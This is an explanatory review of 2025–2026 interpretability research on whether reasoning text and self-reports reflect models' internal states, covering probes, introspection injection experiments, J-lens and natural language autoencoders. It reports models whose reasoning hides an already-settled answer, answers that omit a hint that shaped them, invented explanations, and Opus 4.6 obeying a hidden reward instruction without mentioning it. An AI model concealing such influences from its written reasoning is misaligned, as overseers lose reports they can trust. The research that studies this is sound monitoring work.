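In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked out when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B decided on an answer by comparing three ways to predict the final answer from unfinished reasoning.

One method was a probe that read the activations of every token written so far, learned which tokens to weight most heavily, and gave a probability to each of the four options. The researchers trained it on reasoning cut off at random points, with the model's eventual answer as the target. Simpler probes that read a single token did little better than chance, probably because no one token reliably holds the answer. In another method, *forced answering*, the researchers cut the reasoning off, asked the model to answer immediately, and read the probabilities of the four letters. In the last method, another AI model acted as a monitor, reading only the unfinished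 text and either naming the answer the text had reached or reporting that there was none yet.

If the probe and the forced answers can predict the final choice while the monitor can't, the text does not yet show what the model is going to answer. On MMLU, whose exam questions mostly test recall, this happened from the start. On one question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B more than 90% right after the question ended. The probe's confidence did not change as R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

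Recall explains much of this, because a model that has stored a fact can retrieve it in a forward pass or two, and written steps add little. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that chain of thought often gives negligible improvement on knowledge-heavy tests such as MMLU. Boppana and colleagues suggest that training also contributes, because it mainly rewards correct answers and gives no extra reward for stating early confidence or stopping early.

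On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. These questions probably need more consecutive steps than a model can take without writing. The researchers measured how much faster the monitor's accuracy rose than the other methods' as the text went on. A value of zero means that the monitor's accuracy rose at the same rate as theirs.

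| Model | Easier questions (MMLU), monitor against probe | Harder questions (GPQA-Diamond), monitor against probe |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the hard questions, R1's text kept almost exact pace with the probe, but GPT-OSS-120B's did so only partly. Which questions are easy also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe could predict larger models' answers earlier. For the smallest version of R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

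Stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, and using the probe's answer, saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. So most of the text after that point was unnecessary for most answers.

The measurements don't show that the model was pretending, although the paper calls such text "performative". A person who is 90% sure of an answer may still sensibly check the alternatives, and will keep the answer if the check finds no mistake. The measurements show that the answer was available early and the text gave no sign of it, so someone who reads a long comparison of four options as evidence that the model was undecided could be misled.

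### Changes of mind

Phrases such as "wait" or "now I see" would be especially misleading if models wrote them while their activations showed steady confidence. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every reconsideration, sudden realization and step back in R1's reasoning on MMLU. In the 215 of 522 answers where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90%, the monitor marked about 2 such moments per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest.

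So a change of mind in the text is some evidence of real uncertainty. But a ratio of about two to one doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's summary that these moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe. In one clear case, R1 was working out what a line of code prints in Python 3, and the probe had reached 90% for an answer based on Python 2. At step 38, R1 noted the difference between the versions in its text, and the text and the probe both moved to another answer.

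The link is weaker for individual steps. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a jump in the probe as in other stretches, as we would expect if the text recorded changes that had already happened. This pattern disappeared on the harder questions. In GPT-OSS-120B, the reconsiderations tended to come before the jumps, so writing them may have helped cause the change. The results also shifted substantially with the length of the window. A "wait" is a reasonable sign that the model was uncertain about the question, but it doesn't show when the change happened.

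### Checking every step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues compared the internal activations of nine open models with their written reasoning, step by step, on seven sets of problems. After each step, they used the logit lens to measure the probability that the activations gave to the correct answer's token. They counted the model as committed when this probability was above 0.3, and the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer appeared anywhere in it. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Of the mismatches, 58.0% came at steps where the internal signal had settled and barely moved while the reasoning continued.

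These definitions are rough, because a model that has firmly settled on a wrong answer counts as uncommitted, and a text that mentions the right option while merely considering it counts as having reached the answer. Agreement varied much more between sets of problems than between models. It was 91.4% for one model on a set of logic puzzles and 4.4% for another on ProsQA, a planning test in which the model traces a path through linked categories.

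ProsQA is the hardest case to interpret. Models were almost never right on it without written reasoning and over 94% right with it, so the text clearly mattered. But in some cases the signal marked the answer as settled at the first step. If the model had decided by then, it should have been able to answer straight away, so the signal may reflect something weaker than a decision. One of the paper's main findings, that reasoning helps most where text and signal agree least, also depends on ProsQA. Without that test, the correlation went from −0.42 to 0.09.

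To show that the signal matters to the answer, Li and colleagues ablated it. They took the direction $d$ that stands for the correct answer's token and subtracted it from an activation $h$ at one layer:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d$$

In one model and layer on ProsQA, this switched the answer between right and wrong in 55% of cases, the largest effect, measured on 20 problems. In the smaller models, the largest effect was 38%, over 60 problems. On the graduate science questions, it was 10% or less everywhere.

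At a strength $\alpha$ of 1, the formula removes the direction. At 5, it leaves four times the original amount with the opposite sign, which pushes the model away from the answer. The researchers tried strengths up to 10 and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most. Some outputs at high strength broke down into repeated fragments of the answer word, so part of the 55% may come from general damage. The ablation supports the claim that the signal influences the answer, but it doesn't test whether the later text was unnecessary.

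Two other experiments did test that. In 2,088 cases, the researchers cut the reasoning at a step where the signal had already settled and made the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. In 1,733 cases, they replaced one such step with text from another problem and kept the rest of the reasoning. Accuracy changed by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the same swap at a random step lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

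The cutting experiment found no benefit on competition mathematics or graduate science, which fits the split between easy and hard questions in *Reasoning Theater*. Li and colleagues also report that the model's preferred answer never changed during the steps they had classed as settled, but this adds little because they had selected those steps for showing almost no change.

### What users get to read

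Nearly all of these results come from open models, whose full reasoning outsiders can read. Some providers show only a summary, which complicated the analysis in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a test of how far models can count. Of 80 correct answers beyond a model's measured counting capacity, 30 came with reasoning that contained no actual counting. A reader of such a summary can't tell whether the model counted internally or the summary left the counting out.

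A summary can't have led the model to its answer, because the model's computation ran on the original reasoning. It can omit things the original mentioned. If the full reasoning mentions a hint in 40 of 100 cases and the summaries keep 30 of those mentions, a reader sees a rate of 30% and can't separate the model's omissions from the summaries'. A summary may also lose the original's order and hesitations, so it is a poor guide to when the answer became fixed.

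The final answer usually reveals even less than the reasoning. Young searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Keyword searches are crude, but the gap is too large for that to explain it, and a user who reads only the answer would usually miss what the reasoning disclosed about the hint.

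Newer models are better able than earlier ones to shape their written reasoning when instructed to, so reasoning that looks ordinary is weaker evidence than it used to be. A user who suspects that a detail of the prompt swayed the answer can still test this without seeing any reasoning, by asking several times with the detail and several times without it.

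## Can a model say what it is attending to?

A user can ask a model what it is attending to. The model generates its reply in the same way as the rest of its text, and it can draw on two sources. One is its activations, which may hold information about what it has just computed. Attention can carry that information to the position where the model writes its reply. The other is its training data, which includes many passages in which people explain how they did something. Having learned from these, the model can write a convincing account without using any information about its own processing. If the model does a task much as people do, both sources lead to the same reply. Researchers can tell them apart when the model's method is unusual, or when they have set its internal state themselves.

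### Carrying the one

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing anything down. The model uses two parallel routes. One estimates the total at around 92, and the other works out only the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. A number near 92 that ends in 5 must be 95, and neither route carries a one. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens.

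Claude described adding numbers by the method people learn at school. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of calculating them. The physicist Sabrina Hossenfelder took the example as a sign that Claude lacks self-awareness, according to the blog post *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025). But one wrong account shows only that this reply did not draw on this computation, and other replies might draw on other computations.

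A correct account can also be poor evidence. A model may correctly say that it is a transformer because its developers trained it to say so, without examining itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey therefore requires a model's description to be accurate and also to depend on the state it describes, so that the description would change if the state did. This dependence must be internal, because a model that infers what it was thinking from its own earlier text is doing what any other reader could do.

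### Changing the state, then asking

The soccer and rugby experiment meets the dependence requirement, because Claude's answer changed when the researchers replaced one internal pattern. Gurnee and colleagues repeated it with 14 categories, including countries, languages and animals. They replaced the concept Claude had silently chosen with one outside its ten most likely answers, and counted how often the new concept reached the top five.

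Swapping the J-lens vectors succeeded in 88% of trials. The researchers also split a fuller representation of each concept into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. So what Claude says it was thinking of depends mostly on a small part of its activity.

However, naming a sport is a very easy kind of self-report, since the model only has to say the word that its activations already make likely. Lindsey gives the example of a model that researchers push towards the word "love". Asked what it is thinking about, it may begin with "I am thinking about", because the question invites that, and then write "love" because of the push. The report would be true, although nothing in the model had registered the thought before it wrote the word.

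Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations. They wrote the start of its reply, which claimed to have detected one, and left Claude to name it. Without any injection, the most likely word was "elephant", which the J-lens had already shown while Claude was processing the user's message. When the researchers injected the vector for "lightning" during that message, Claude named lightning, and injections of this kind worked in most trials. The word came only where the reply had to name the thought, so the injection wasn't simply making Claude say it throughout. But the experiment can't show whether Claude would have noticed anything on its own, because the researchers wrote the claim that it had.

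### Asking whether anything is there

Lindsey's main experiment tests noticing. To obtain a pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude's activation after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Adding this difference $v$ to an activation $h$ injects the concept at a strength of $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v$$

Researchers told Claude that they can inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if Claude first said it detected something and then named the concept correctly. The yes-or-no question matters because a pattern for "bread" pushes a model towards the word "bread", but there is no obvious reason for it to push the model towards "yes". Injecting the same patterns during unrelated questions whose answer was "no" did not make Claude say "yes" more often.

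Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. When it was asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", with no explanation of the experiment, its reply suggested success after 2 of 50 injections.

Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026) repeated it on several others, including Gemma 3 27B.

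| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed it and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | Not given separately | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layers (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layers (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without its refusal pattern (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

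The rates are not strictly comparable. Those for Qwen and Llama leave out incoherent replies, which are common at high injection strengths, and those for Gemma come from a weaker injection than the one that works best on the ordinary model. The false-alarm rates of zero also come from few trials. A model that raises false alarms 10% of the time would have about a 1 in 24 chance of producing none in 30 trials.

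The last row of the table shows how much training affects what a model reports about itself. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, and Gemma then detected six times as many injections, with only a few more false alarms. They suspect that training a model to refuse also trains it to deny having thoughts. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that there was nothing to report.

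Training also seems to create the ability. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. OLMo's developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. Accurate reports first appeared when it learned to prefer the better of two replies; learning to imitate example conversations had not been enough. Training a model directly on the task works better still. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera (2025) raised a small model's accuracy at detecting injections from 0.4% to 85% on held-out test cases.

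An accurate report can come with an invented explanation. Lindsey asked Claude for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into Claude's activations from before the answer, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. So the reply depended on the earlier activations, as a real self-report should, but the reason Claude gave had no basis in them.

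### Noticing without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald examined cases where the models detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Qwen made this error 4,733 times, guessing "apple" in 74.8% of cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should have resembled the injected concepts, but they did not. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is. On this view, correct guesses occur because the injected pattern also makes its own word more likely.

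They tested this by putting the injected word into the model's earlier turn in the conversation, where the model could read it. In Qwen, this hint raised the rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and the rate of noticing by at most 11.4. It helped naming more than noticing at every layer they tested, which suggests that the two rely on different processes.

Some of Qwen's yes answers may not be reports of injections. At one of its best-performing settings, it also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than to these, so its answers did reflect the injections to some extent. At many other layers, though, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

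*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether the models specifically detect a change to their activations. In Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic, without changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

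Singh and colleagues compare this with a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number passes a threshold. The message would be reliable, but the program would have no representation of its own state. They conclude only that this experiment can't establish that the models have such representations, not that the models lack them.

They also re-examined a test in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input text did as well as the models or better. A model can therefore appear to report on its own activations when it is only inferring the labels from text that anyone could read.

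Other results are more favourable. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models can access information about how they choose responses that outsiders cannot, although how well they use it varies between models and tasks. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and others that comes close to asking a model what it attends to. Plunkett's team trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different features of the options, and the models could then report those weights accurately. However, the models may have been recalling something they had learned about themselves rather than observing the decision as they made it.

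### Gate heads and router heads

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues traced how such a report arises. Their prompt contains ten labelled tokens. They inject a concept at one of them, or at none, and the model must answer with that token's label or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't infer anything from its own text, and no second AI model has to judge a free-form reply. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

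| Model | Named the right position | Said "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the positions. Llama gave a false alarm in more than a third of clean trials, and in 87% of them when the labels were digits in a shuffled order. The success rates are also inflated, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that the models located best in a preliminary test. But the models scored below chance on random patterns of the same size, so they were not responding only to the size of the disturbance.

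The researchers then looked for the attention heads that determine whether the model reports anything, which they call *gate heads*. They used 32 of them, about 3% to 4% of each model's heads, in the middle layers, and tested them by copying their outputs from one run into another. Copying outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one made the model name a position more often. Copying outputs from a run without an injection into a run with one made it answer "none" more often.

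One or two *router heads* in a later layer then help determine which position the model names. The researchers combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one position with router-head outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run with no injection, the models often answered "none" even if the router heads supplied a location. A model can therefore have information about where something happened but fail to report it because of a separate process.

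The gate heads also partly explain why models report some concepts and miss others. Injecting the concepts that models located well changed these heads' keys only 1.1 to 1.2 times as much as injecting the others, but the heads' queries matched the change 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. Whether a model reports an injected concept thus depends more on how strongly the queries match the change than on how big the change is. The study covers three fairly small models and one artificial task, so the same heads may not matter when a model describes itself in ordinary conversation.

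Zou and colleagues think detecting an anomaly can count as introspection. They count a report as introspective if it depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of that change into words. They disagree with Singh and colleagues largely about what to call the ability. Someone who wants to know what a model is attending to needs the content, and on free-form questions models get the content wrong more often than anything else.

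### Information that does not reach the answer

Models also hold information that their answers leave out. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials in which Qwen and Llama had denied detecting anything. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, and the last layers lowered it again.

Training can change how much of its information a model uses. Laubrock, whose probes could tell human from AI-written German texts when the models' own answers could not, compared six models before and after their training as assistants. Their sensitivity fell by 0.34 on average. Sensitivity is 0 for a model that can't tell the two kinds of text apart and negative for one that ranks them the wrong way round, so a model that started at 0 would end up ranking a human and an AI text correctly about 40% of the time, which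 is worse than chance. In a pilot test with commercial models, GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. But Claude's confidence ratings would have ranked an AI message as more likely to be AI-written than a human one in 69% to 90% of pairs, so it had information that its yes-or-no answers didn't show.

Training had the opposite effect on another task, judging statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several models answered badly until they were trained as assistants. Laubrock also added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to one model's training data. Its answers then improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong on chat messages. These judgments are about texts, not about the model itself,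 but a self-report has to pass from activations to words in the same way, so a small amount of training could distort it too.

The question can affect what is available to report. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, a passage leads up to an adjective. When Claude was asked for the next word, it gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the J-lens. When Claude was asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" was among the top words in the J-lens at three positions in the same passage.

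In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) investigated how this happens, mainly in the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Each prompt had a table that paired languages with letters, such as "Japanese" with K, and a passage in one of those languages. The model had to name the language, give its letter, or say whether the passage contained a question mark. A single probe could identify the language in all these conditions. Even when the model was asked about question marks, the probe was right 57.5% of the time, compared with at most 9% when the labels were shuffled. In the J-lens, however, the language was more prominent when the task required it.

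Mazaheri found that attention heads gather the information from other positions and bring it to the one where the model answers, in layers a little over halfway through the network. This counts against the explanation that the information was already there and the task determined whether it could enter the J-space. At the layer where this gathering peaked, attention moved the J-lens readout 16 times as far when the model needed the language as when it didn't. Copying activations from these layers in a run on a Swedish passage, for example, into a run on a Japanese one could make the model give the letter that the Japanese run's table assigned to Swedish. The model gave that letter 23 to 40 percentage points more often than an unrelated wrong letter.

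A larger J-lens readout did not always mean a larger effect on the answer. Three parts of the network changed the readout by almost the same amount, but their effects on the answer differed more than sevenfold. The detailed results also come from one model and mostly one task.

If self-reports work the same way, asking a model what it is attending to makes it collect information it might otherwise have left in place. The reply could then describe the model's state accurately as it was after the question but poorly as it was before.

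### A model of its own attention

A system could reliably report what it is attending to if it kept track of its attention. According to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain does this with a simplified model of its own attention, much like its rough model of where the limbs are. It uses this model to predict and direct attention. Graziano offers this as a theory of consciousness, but researchers can look for such a model without settling whether the theory explains consciousness.

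*Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, 2026) cites a requirement from a 2023 checklist by Butlin and others, "a predictive model representing and enabling control over the current state of attention". A transformer's attention weights do not meet this requirement, because they are the attention itself and not a representation of it. A system could have such a predictive model without producing any visible statement about its attention. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), a commentary on the J-space research that also mentions Graziano's theory, describes self-monitoring as a report that a system makes to itself and that may never affect its behaviour.

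Most of the direct tests that Normandale and colleagues describe use small agents that learn by trial and error to work together. Researchers gave these agents a signal showing where they and the other agents were attending, and cooperation improved. In work by Premakumar and others, agents with a model of attention also became easier for other agents to predict. These results show that an attention model is useful to a system when someone builds it in, but not that a language model develops one by itself. Normandale and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pepper and others as evidence that large language models monitor and adjust their attention during tasks.

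They also propose a stricter test, in which researchers would look inside a language model for a variable that seems to represent its attention, change it, and check whether the model's priorities and its report of them both shift as predicted. The experiments on injected concepts cover only part of this, because they change a concept and measure the report. The J-lens readouts from the citrus experiment suggest that Claude represented the act of concentrating as well as its object. But a readout can't show that Claude uses this representation to direct its attention.

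Lindsey's results also suggest several narrow mechanisms rather than one general model. Detecting an injected thought worked best at a layer about two thirds of the way through Claude, while judging whether it had meant to say a word depended on a layer just over halfway through. The router heads suggest an even simpler possibility. When Zou and colleagues redirected these heads' attention to a different token, the models most often named the position that matched it, though Gemma did so less consistently. In this narrow task, the models' reports follow the attention of a few heads and don't require a representation of that attention.

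The gaze heads that follow a description across a comic strip would allow a more direct test. Researchers can already point these heads at any panel, so they could ask the model which panel it is looking at and check whether its answer changes with their target. It might not, since the model's numbering of the panels did not change when Gandikota and Bau moved the heads' target.

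## Can tools that read activations do better?

Researchers can read a model's activations directly instead of relying on its account of itself. But someone has to choose how to turn those thousands of numbers into something a person can understand. That choice differs from tool to tool, so the tools go wrong in different ways.

### What each tool assumes

| Tool | What it needs | What it returns | What it assumes |
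|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Examples labelled by people | A score for one property | The labels mark that property and nothing else |
| Logit lens | Only the model | A ranked list of tokens | Middle layers already use the last layer's format |
| J-lens | A sample of ordinary texts | A ranked list of tokens | An idea's average effect on later words identifies it |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two more language models and a long training run | A short description in English | A text that lets a network rebuild the activation also describes it |

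A probe detects only what its maker trained it to detect. Gurnee and colleagues warn that it may also find information that the model holds but doesn't use, such as a customer's sex when the model offers everyone the same refund. A probe can also learn a shortcut. If all the French texts in its training examples are recipes, it may respond to food instead of French.

The two lenses don't need labels, but they can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary. The J-lens shows the idea of a prompt injection as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. Some abstract ideas may be spread so thinly over many tokens that none of them stands out. A list of words also has no grammar, so "The nurse thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the nurse" could give the same readout.

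Both lenses also miss what happens in the attention patterns. If "lemon" appears in the readout at some position, neither lens shows which earlier position supplied it. The match between query and key that picked out that position may not correspond to any word. Nanda describes the J-lens as a tool for finding the variables a model stores, and finding them tells us little about how the model computes them.

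### Turning an activation into text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a type of autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds the input from the compressed version. Here the compressed version is a passage of English, so the tool isn't limited to single words.

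The tool has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and it writes four or five short snippets about it. The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description and produces a guess at the original activation. Training has these steps:

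1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text cut off at random points, and writes what a model might be "thinking" about at each cut. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This is the *warm start*.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of a new activation, with some randomness.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into an activation, and software measures its squared distance from the original.
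4. The software adjusts the reconstructor to make its guesses closer. It also rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that gave a small distance, which makes similar descriptions more likely.
5. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its style after the warm start.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat over a large number of activations. The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

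$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean activation}}$$

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. Scores were 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. For Gemma 3 27B, training after the warm start took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical.

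This score does not directly reward text for being readable or true. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the score kept rising. To check the finished tool for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly after each change, so the reconstructor seems to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

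### What the descriptions have found

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. At the line break, before Claude had written anything, the description referred repeatedly to a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation at the line break. When this change was strong enough, the "rabbit" endings disappeared and most lines ended in "mouse" or "house". The researchers count about half the attempts as successful, and some lines came out odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

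In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language, and nobody understood why. In one example, the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. This is one of the tool's most convincing successes because the training data is evidence that doesn't depend on the tool.

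### Fluent and wrong

The descriptions also contain many false claims, which are easy to check when they concern the text the model has read. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a royal chronicle that the passage didn't mention. For Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, about 64% of claims about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of claims that gave a detail. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and check any finding by another method.

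*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from the summer 2026 cohort of the MATS research programme, tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's guesses in the warm start. The team trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one run, they ended every guess with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Further training removed that sentence within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies doesn't help rebuild any particular activation. In another run, they asked Claude to make every statement in its guesses false.

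| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended with almost the same score, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. This is probably because the last paragraph of a description is about the final word of the text, which Claude usually quoted correctly even when it was trying to be wrong. An autoencoder trained only on these last paragraphs reached 0.67, so the rest of the description can be false without lowering the score much.

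Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, reports that the descriptions become more informative during training. For the Claude models, scores on five tests of known information rose, while the rate of false claims stayed about the same. In a study of Qwen, the share of true claims fell by nearly two thirds. That study used a small model and a fifth of the usual training texts, so its figures may not apply to Claude. But the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, with a reconstruction score of 0.61, scored lower than the Qwen one and made far more true claims. A good reconstruction score is therefore a poor guide to whether a description is accurate.

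### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score can't show whether a description explains an activation, because a text can identify the activation and still be wrong about what it does. They imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part helps the reconstructor find the right activation, but the reconstructor may not need the second part, which explains what the activation does. If someone replaced that explanation with a false one, such as that the model is guessing the reader's social class, the score would change only because the new words changed the rebuilt activation, not because they were false.

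They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the internal feature for "Texas" with the one for "California", the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If "Texas" had not been a step towards the answer, the replacement should not have changed it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that the score favours true claims. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that we would expect this order if the score rewards closeness to the right topic. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what the model was doing with that text.

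One objection is that editing a description can change what the model does, as it did with "mouse". A stronger example is a test in which the system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to one activation, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change of this kind had less effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the descriptions captured a belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld think the state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

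This disagreement doesn't matter much for the question of attention, because on either reading, information about the reward affected Claude's choice without appearing in its reply. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

Šekrst and Geld are right about what the score measures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree, since they back up their case studies with other methods. The harder problem is that such checks are hardest to do where people most want the tool, such as when looking for a hidden goal in a model whose training data contains no clue. Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the two parts of a description separately and treating any claim about purpose as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it.

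### What outsiders made of the J-lens

Anthropic invited three commentaries on the J-lens research. The most enthusiastic, by Dehaene and Naccache, called it a landmark in consciousness research and asked for further tests, one of which Anthropic ran. Claude read a passage that implied a concept without naming it, such as one that mentioned croissants and the Louvre to imply France. It then had to name either that concept or a different one of the same kind. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" early in the middle layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked to. But when Claude was supposed to name a different country, the removal made it answer "France" about five times as often. Dehaene and colleagues compare this to the prefrontal cortex's role in holding back an obvious response.

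Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that some of Claude's representations are available for reporting and reasoning in a way that others are not. They are not yet convinced that these representations form one connected system, and they remain very uncertain whether Claude has experiences. One doubt is that the J-lens selects vectors for their effect on later words, so we should expect those vectors to have wide effects even if each one works differently. They also doubt the estimates of how many ideas the J-space holds at once. A model may have one representation for "sheepdog", which isn't a single token, and several tokens for "dog", so a count of tokens can be too low or too high.

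Nanda's team built its own J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, with these results:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model says it chose | A weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Finding the concept behind text in other languages, or behind a misspelling | Replicated |
| Swapping the unspoken step of a factual question | Worked, but swapping the answer itself always worked better |
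| Planning rhymes; steps in arithmetic | Did not replicate |

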